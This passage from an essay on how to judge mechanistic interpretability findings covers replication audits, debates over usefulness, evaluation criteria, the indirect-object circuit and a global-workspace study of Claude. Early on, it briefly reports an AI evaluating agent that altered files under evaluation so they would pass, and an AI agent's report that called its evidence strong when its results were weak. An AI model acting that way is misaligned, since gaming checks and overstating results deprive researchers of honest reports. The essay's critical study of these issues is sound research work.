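| Indirect-object circuit | AI agent | The report called its evidence strong, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference |
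| Unanswerable questions | AI agent | Ablating the circuit had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components |
| Acronyms | AI agent | The report gave a correlation of 0.66 from only 20 examples; the full set gave 0.72 |
| Erasing concepts from a model | People | The code for two reported analyses was missing |
| Characters' beliefs | People | One file was damaged and would not open |

The indirect-object case is the most worrying because the negative percentage means that the circuit favoured the wrong name on average, yet the report supported the published account. Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent may have relied on what it remembered of earlier papers. If so, a successful replication by an AI agent could be weak evidence, because its conclusion may come from those papers rather than from its own results.

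A project failed if it missed one checklist item in any of three runs, and the items included repeated blocks of code, so the 90% figure isn't the share of findings that were false. Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so the overall rates don't measure how reliable published papers are.

Running the code made the evaluation more accurate. The agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgements, while versions that couldn't run code agreed on only about 45% on average. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, plus 51 they had missed. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each project. In early runs, the agent also sometimes altered the files it was evaluating so that they would pass.

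Code can also run without errors and reproduce a mistaken interpretation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Rerunning either analysis would not have resolved the contradiction. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results that are too small for a paper of their own. This would help readers learn that a claim is disputed, but settling the dispute would still take new experiments.

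### The case for judging interpretability by its usefulness

Some researchers prefer to judge a description by whether it is useful in practice. Stephen Casper argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that interpretability tools should be judged by how well they work on practical problems, such as finding a deliberately planted fault in a network. Lan and colleagues cite his warning about demonstrations that use only favourable tasks or hand-picked examples.

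In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes did better, especially on kinds of requests absent from the training data, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposed starting from a concrete problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on a task that stands in for the real goal. They no longer treated complete reverse engineering as the main aim, although they left some room for exploration.

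In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are complex systems whose behaviour people can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out too much. They recommended studying how whole networks represent things instead of starting from small parts.

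*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from 2023, explains how much an account might leave out. One way to measure this is to replace a component with a program that does only what the description claims:

share explained = (loss with the component ablated − loss with the program) / (loss with the component ablated − loss of the intact model)

*Loss* measures the model's errors in predicting text. Suppose that ablating an induction head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.10, and replacing the head with a program for strict induction gives a loss of 3.085. The program recovers 0.015 of the lost 0.10, so the description explains 15% of what the head contributes. Participants in the dialogue thought 10% to 20% was plausible for real induction heads. For another head in GPT-2 small, which reduces the chance of repeating certain words, researchers had explained 77%, or 30%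 to 40% with a more specific description.

Sceptics argued that even a high percentage of performance explained could be misleading for a whole model. Much of a language model's performance comes from simple abilities such as basic grammar, which GPT-2 small already has. An explanation could therefore account for 90% of GPT-4's performance and still omit everything that made GPT-4 more capable than its predecessors. By a rough estimate, an explanation would need to account for about 99% to avoid this problem.

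The other side replied that the ablation itself may cause some of the lost performance by putting the model in an unfamiliar state. They also argued that an incomplete explanation can be useful if it covers the few important differences between the models. This seems right for narrow questions. An engineer who wants to know why a model refuses a harmless request doesn't need an account of how the model handles grammar. Incompleteness is a much stronger objection when the goal is to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because such a mechanism could be in the unexplained 1%.

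### Replies to the practical critics

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are deterministic systems that people designed. This is only partly convincing, because people designed the architecture and the training but not the computations that training produced.

His examples of practical benefits are stronger. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of examining vision networks to design a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve *state space models*, an alternative to transformers. The description of induction heads was useful even though, by the estimates in the dialogue, it explains only a small part of what they do.

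Potts's broader definition also includes informal analyses of how networks behave, such as the work that led to better ways of representing word positions in transformers. A critic could accept all of this and still doubt that searching for circuits is worthwhile, because the definition includes work that hardly anyone opposes.

Potts concedes that interpretability has had no comparable success in AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. Potts says that if he were responsible for a model's safety, he would rely on extensive behavioural testing in the near term while investing in interpretability for later.

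Potts wrote this in August 2025. In 2026, natural-language autoencoders came closer to the success he wanted when their descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to mistranslated training data that had caused a model to reply in Russian to an English message. But that error was visible without the descriptions, and a search of the training data might also have found its cause.

### From useful to true

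Usefulness is weak evidence for a description if a wrong description would have been just as useful. Researchers could use Jacopin's rhyme features to change the next word whether or not the model had a plan. Similarly, they can edit a model's facts by changing weights that may not store those facts.

A true description can also have no practical use yet. Engineers can use an image classifier without knowing about curve detectors, but that is no reason to doubt that the neurons respond to curves. Potts gives the example of number theory, which seemed to have no practical value until modern encryption. Similarly, DeepMind's negative result shows that SAEs were a poor choice for detecting harmful requests, but it doesn't settle whether their features describe something real in the model.

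Comparing a detector based on a described feature with a simpler method shows how much the detector's success depends on the description. Suppose a detector built from an interpretable feature identifies 94% of harmful requests, while guessing would identify 50%. If a linear probe trained on the same examples identifies 96% with the same rate of false alarms, an engineer has no practical reason to prefer the feature unless she also needs its explanation. In that case, the detector's high score is also poor evidence that the feature's description is correct, because the probe did at least as well without one.

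The comparison also has to include the work of finding a hypothesis to test. A researcher can train a probe for harmful requests only because she already knows what she wants to detect. Lindsey and colleagues make this argument for their own resource-intensive method, accepting that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis but expecting that finding it will often be harder. The research on rhymes supports them. A CLT with 30 million features suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning its rhymes, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. Maar and colleagues could then look for planning in 23 other models using little more than a difference between averages.

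## Proposed criteria, applied to two findings

A description can correctly predict the result of one experiment and fail to predict the next, and engineers can make good use of a wrong description. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed standards that combine different tests. The standards overlap, but they would sometimes lead to different verdicts on the same finding.

### Four sets of standards

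Hu and colleagues draw their standards from the history of neuroscience. They begin with a rule about measurement: before interpreting a result, a researcher should ask how much of it depends on the way she measured it. The effect of patching, for instance, can change with the inputs that supply the replacement activations and with the metric she chooses. Five principles follow:

1. Treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
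2. Check whether the network uses the information that the unit represents.
3. Find out what a component does, as well as whether it matters.
4. Find out how the components depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and models, and reconsider the unit if necessary.

The fifth principle leads back to the first, so Hu and colleagues describe the principles as a cycle rather than a checklist. A single study may cover only part of the cycle.

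Lee and colleagues want to use interpretability to evaluate models, and they ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. By "reproducible" they mean more than getting the same result from the same code. A method should find the same mechanism on every run, and the interpretation should still hold for inputs unlike the ones that suggested it. A predictive claim lets a researcher anticipate a model's failures before anyone has seen them. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods:

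| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A *concept bottleneck model* has to reach its decision through concepts that experts specified, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. An expert can correct one concept and see whether the decision improves, but the concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

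No family meets all three standards, but the ratings are too coarse to judge a single finding. A probe might reach the same accuracy on every run without showing that the network uses the information. The four families also don't include circuit analysis.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation first has to meet their definition of a mechanistic one, which requires testable predictions and a causal chain. To choose between explanations that do, they give most weight to simplicity, *fruitfulness* (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made) and being *hard to vary*. For the last of these they use a score:

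score = log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score, so a feature label whose score keeps rising with each added exception was easy to vary. Suppose an exception takes 5 bits to write down and makes the observed activations four times as probable. Adding it gains 2 bits (log₂ 4) but uses 5, so the score falls by 3 and the original label stands.

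They also value *co-explanation*, which measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than separately:

co-explanation = log(probability of all the observations together / product of their separate probabilities)

Suppose two explanations both give each of two results a probability of 1/2. The first treats the results as independent, so the probability of both is 1/4. The second traces both results to the same attention head, so they always occur together and the probability of both is 1/2. The second explanation makes the pair twice as probable, which is one bit of co-explanation (log₂ 2).

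Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit research weak in this respect, because most researchers study one circuit at a time and few look for general laws. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

Barez and colleagues propose the most detailed protocol. A researcher defines the behaviour, chooses baselines such as random directions, and applies her method with several seeds and settings. She then reports on five dimensions, including those on which the method did badly:

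- **attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance the method gives to each part matches the measured effect of intervening on it;
- **completeness:** how much of the behaviour the parts account for;
- **stability:** whether the result survives changes of seed, settings or wording;
- **causal validity:** whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- **human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people understand or repair the model.

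Each dimension comes with formulas. For example, this one measures stability across different wordings of the same input:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across wordings / average squared effect)

The consistency is 1 if ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2 for every wording, and 0 if ablation lowers it by 2 for half of the wordings and raises it by 2 for the others. The proposed test of human interpretability is to ask people to predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises their accuracy from 60% to 75%, it has a utility of 15 percentage points.

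Barez and colleagues accept that any threshold for success may be arbitrary and that the full protocol could be too expensive for large studies.

The four proposals ask different questions about the five kinds of claim:

| Claim | Hu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | *Evaluating Explanations* | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern exists | Does it depend on the measurement? | Does it recur on every run? | Does it refer to something real in the model? | Is it stable, and does it beat random baselines? |
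| A label fits | Is this the right unit to label? | Does the label hold for unfamiliar inputs? | Does it fit later data, and is it hard to vary? | Do people agree on it, and does it help them predict? |
| A unit has a causal role | Does the network use it, and for what? | Could an intervention have refuted the claim? | Does the explanation identify a cause? | Is the unit necessary, sufficient and specific? |
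| Units form a mechanism | How do the parts depend on one another? | No separate test | Is the causal chain continuous, and is the account simple? | How much of the behaviour do the parts explain? |
| The result generalises | What stays the same across models? | Does it predict failures on new kinds of input? | Does one account cover many cases? | Does it survive new seeds and wordings? |

### Where the standards conflict

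All four proposals call for causal evidence, not just a convincing picture, to support claims about what a part does. They disagree about how to treat an unstable finding. If a feature disappears when a researcher retrains a sparse autoencoder with another seed, it fails Lee and colleagues' standard. Hu and colleagues would look for something more stable at another level, such as the subspace that the features share.

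Moving to another level can be productive, but a researcher who chooses a vaguer description each time the last one fails may end up with one that no result could contradict. She can guard against this by stating the new description before testing it on seeds she hasn't used.

The proposals also differ on whether simplicity should count in an explanation's favour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a sign of truth. Barez and colleagues worry that current practice rewards "explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful", and they score human interpretability separately so that readers can see when an explanation is clear but inaccurate. Hu and colleagues expect that some behaviours will need explanations based on whole populations of neurons, which are harder to picture than a single selective neuron.

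Part of this disagreement comes from treating "simple" and "readable" as the same thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure simplicity by the number of parts in an explanation, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. By these measures, a short formula can be simpler than a long explanation in everyday words and still be much harder to read, so their preference for simplicity doesn't directly favour explanations that people find clear.

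The rest of the disagreement is real, as the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small shows. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to match the model's behaviour and to include every relevant head but no unnecessary ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these aims conflict. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model's normal score about as well as the full circuit, so someone judging by score and simplicity would choose it. But the smaller circuit would wrongly predict a large drop in score when the Name Movers are removed, because it lacks the backup heads that replace them.

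It therefore makes sense to compare simplicity only between explanations that predict the results of interventions about equally well. A readable but less faithful explanation can still serve as a summary if the researcher reports the loss in accuracy.

### The indirect-object circuit, claim by claim

Researchers have retested this circuit since 2022, so there is more evidence about it than about most descriptive findings:

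| Claim | Well supported | Weakened by later work | Not tested in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Certain heads attend to the right name, and others to the repeated one | Nothing important | Attention in text that doesn't follow the templates |
| Labels | The Name Movers' weights copy names | "Indirect object" is too narrow, since many of the heads also help to choose a colour | How the Induction heads signal a position |
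| Causal role | The S-Inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser extent the name itself | Little, since a later check mostly confirmed the connections | The effect of removing the heads on unrelated tasks |
| Mechanism | The 26 heads match the model better than random parts do | The circuit failed three strict statistical tests and outperformed the model on new sentences | The contribution of the MLPs |
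| Generality | The same heads matter on new kinds of sentence, and a larger model has a similar circuit | The three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model handles two repeated names | Whether other models use the same circuit |

The mechanism is the weakest part, and Barez and colleagues' formula for sufficiency can hide this because a score far above 1 can look like an excellent result. The circuit scores 0.87 on the original sentences, but 3.17/1.23, or about 2.58, on Nainani and colleagues' sentences with a third "Mary". A faithful circuit would score close to 1, so a score of 2.58 means that the circuit does something the model doesn't.

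Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their explanation helps people predict the model's answers. For some sentences, it might make their predictions worse. Someone who relied on the three-step algorithm would expect the model to fail when both names occur twice, but the model still ranked the right name higher 77% of the time. Someone who didn't know about the circuit and assumed that the model usually gets such sentences right would have predicted its behaviour better.

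This failure also counts in favour of how Wang and colleagues stated their claim. Their algorithm was specific enough to be wrong about particular sentences, which is what Lee and colleagues ask for. A vaguer claim, such as "these heads help the model keep track of names", would have passed the same test, but researchers would have learned less from it.

The evidence for generality depends on what researchers vary. Hu and colleagues report that circuits' algorithms generally stay fairly constant across training, tasks and model size, even when the components change. On new sentences within GPT-2 small, however, the heads held up better than the algorithm. The claim that a circuit generalises is therefore incomplete unless researchers specify whether they mean the algorithm or the components, and what they varied.

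The evidence strongly supports a list of important heads and a partial account of what several of them do. It doesn't support calling them *the* complete circuit for the task, particularly since Mahale obtained very different circuits by varying the search settings.

### A global workspace in Claude

*Global workspace theory* is a neuroscientific account of consciousness. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors working in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that something similar develops in Anthropic's Claude models. The paper examines which information a model can report and reason with, and takes no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

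Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, improves on an older tool called the *logit lens*. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it directly into scores for the next token, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This works badly in early layers, where the activations have a different format. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do. The researchers measured how a small change to an activation affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

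*J* = average of (change in the final activation / change in the activation at this layer)

token scores = softmax(*U* × norm(*J* × activation))

*U* is the model's own matrix for turning its final activation into token scores, and "norm" is a rescaling step. Averaging shrinks effects that occur in only one context. A direction that raises the score of "orange" by 10 in one text out of 1,000 has an average effect of only 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that raises it by 1 in every text. The lens therefore lists the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

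Gurnee and colleagues then define the *J-space*, the set of all activations formed by combining a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and "lemon". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction, but less often than telling the model to think about it.

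The comparison with the no-instruction condition is good evidence that these patterns exist and depend on the task, but the evidence for their labels is weaker. Barez and colleagues point out that the lens shows single tokens, so "photo" might be the start of "photoperiodism" or of many other words. There are also more word directions than dimensions in the activation, so many combinations of words can describe the same activation exactly. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens produces mostly noise.

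In the intervention test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, using replacement words outside the model's ten most likely answers.

They also wanted to know whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each concept, they recorded the model's activation after the request "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part and a remainder, and scaled every change to the same size:

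| What they exchanged | Trials in which the new word reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The J-space part had a striking effect given that it contained only 6% to 7% of the variance in the concept's representation, but the comparison is partly circular. The researchers chose the word directions because they make the model say particular words, so whatever remains after removing them should be worse at making the model say those words. The table shows that the lens works as intended, but it is weaker evidence for a workspace. Reaching the top five is also easier than changing the answer.

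Other interventions avoid this circularity because they change more than the word in question. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment that replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked for the country's currency before the euro, the model answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta", but it continued the passage in Spanish. The change affected several kinds of question but not routine next-word prediction, which wouldn't be expected from an ordinary direction for saying "French".

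The workspace account also led to an unusual prediction about training. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they had not trained directly. This could also happen in a model without a workspace, since training on ethical statements might have a broad effect. Better evidence for the account is that most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the newly added concepts from the J-space.

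### What the borrowed term adds

"Global workspace" is worth borrowing if it predicts things that "directions that promote words" doesn't. The theory predicts that a workspace has limited room, so its contents should compete. It also predicts *ignition*, in which information enters the workspace suddenly and completely instead of by degrees. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, proposed several tests of this kind, and the Anthropic team ran some of them while both papers were still in draft:

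- When the evidence was ambiguous, early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one possibility.
- When the model had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, it did somewhat worse.
- When the first word of a sequence determined the last, removing the J-space harmed the model's prediction if other words came in between, but not if the two words were adjacent. These results are preliminary.
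- A passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to avoid naming the country it implied. Removing the concept from the early part of the workspace made the model fail about five times as often. It could still name the country when asked to.

Dehaene and Naccache consider these results promising but say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They also list features of the brain's workspace that Claude lacks. Loops between brain regions sustain the workspace, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The J-space also shares its neurons with everything else, but the brain probably has neurons specialised for its workspace.

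The size of the workspace shows why Hu and colleagues put measurement first. Gurnee and colleagues count about 25 active word directions, far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. But many of those words describe the same idea, and a later analysis found about six coherent ideas in total, with one or two in each layer. Whether Claude's workspace looks much larger than a person's therefore depends on whether we count words or ideas.

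Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space has many of the functions of the brain's workspace but only some of its architecture. Their title omits this qualification and describes the representations as forming "a global workspace". Anthropic's announcement of the paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the subject by discussing the thoughts that people are conscious of. A reader who saw only the title and the announcement could easily mistake the finding for a claim about experience.

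The comparison may also be useful to neuroscientists. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model can supply a precise hypothesis about the outside world, but that the hypothesis needs independent evidence from outside the model. Dehaene and Naccache use the finding this way when they suggest checking whether the human prefrontal cortex also stores conscious and unconscious information in the same neurons.

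### What independent researchers have said

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They know the theory as well as anyone, but its successful application reflects well on their work, and they wrote at Anthropic's invitation after several exchanges with the team. Their commentary is best read as expert criticism that improved the study, but it doesn't replace a test by people unconnected to the study.

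In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI could be conscious, consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced. They are uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace, and very uncertain whether language models have experiences.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed key results on two other Claude models. Because all three come from one developer, replications on other developers' models are better evidence that the findings generalize. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research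 neither shows nor rules out that Claude has subjective experiences.

The evidence is strongest for the claims that the J-space contains task-related words and that changing them alters what the model reports. The Spanish experiment and the ablations are good evidence that it also has a wider role in reasoning. The claim that it works like the brain's workspace is still a hypothesis, though a productive one, because it has already led to experiments that could have failed.

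### Questions to ask of any descriptive report

A report only has to answer the questions that go with its claims.

| Kind of claim | Question | An answer that should lower your confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern exists | Could the method, the input or the observer have produced it? | The pattern disappears when the researchers change one step of the analysis |
| A pattern exists | How many units did the researchers inspect? | They don't say, and the pattern is simple enough to arise by chance |
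| A pattern exists because of training | What does the same analysis find in a random network? | Nearly the same thing |
| A label fits | Does it fit weak activations and other kinds of input? | The report shows only the strongest examples |
| A label fits | Which rival label did the researchers try to rule out? | Every input they tested fits both labels |
| A unit has a causal role | What did they change, and what happened? | They only trained a probe |
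| A unit has a causal role | How does the effect compare with patching the whole component? | One learned direction has a much larger effect than the component that contains it |
| Units form a mechanism | Which other explanations fit the same evidence? | The report describes "the" circuit, but another search finds a different one |
| Units form a mechanism | What does a term borrowed from another science predict? | Nothing beyond what the researchers had already observed |
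| The result generalises | On which inputs and models did it fail? | The researchers tested one model on one kind of sentence |
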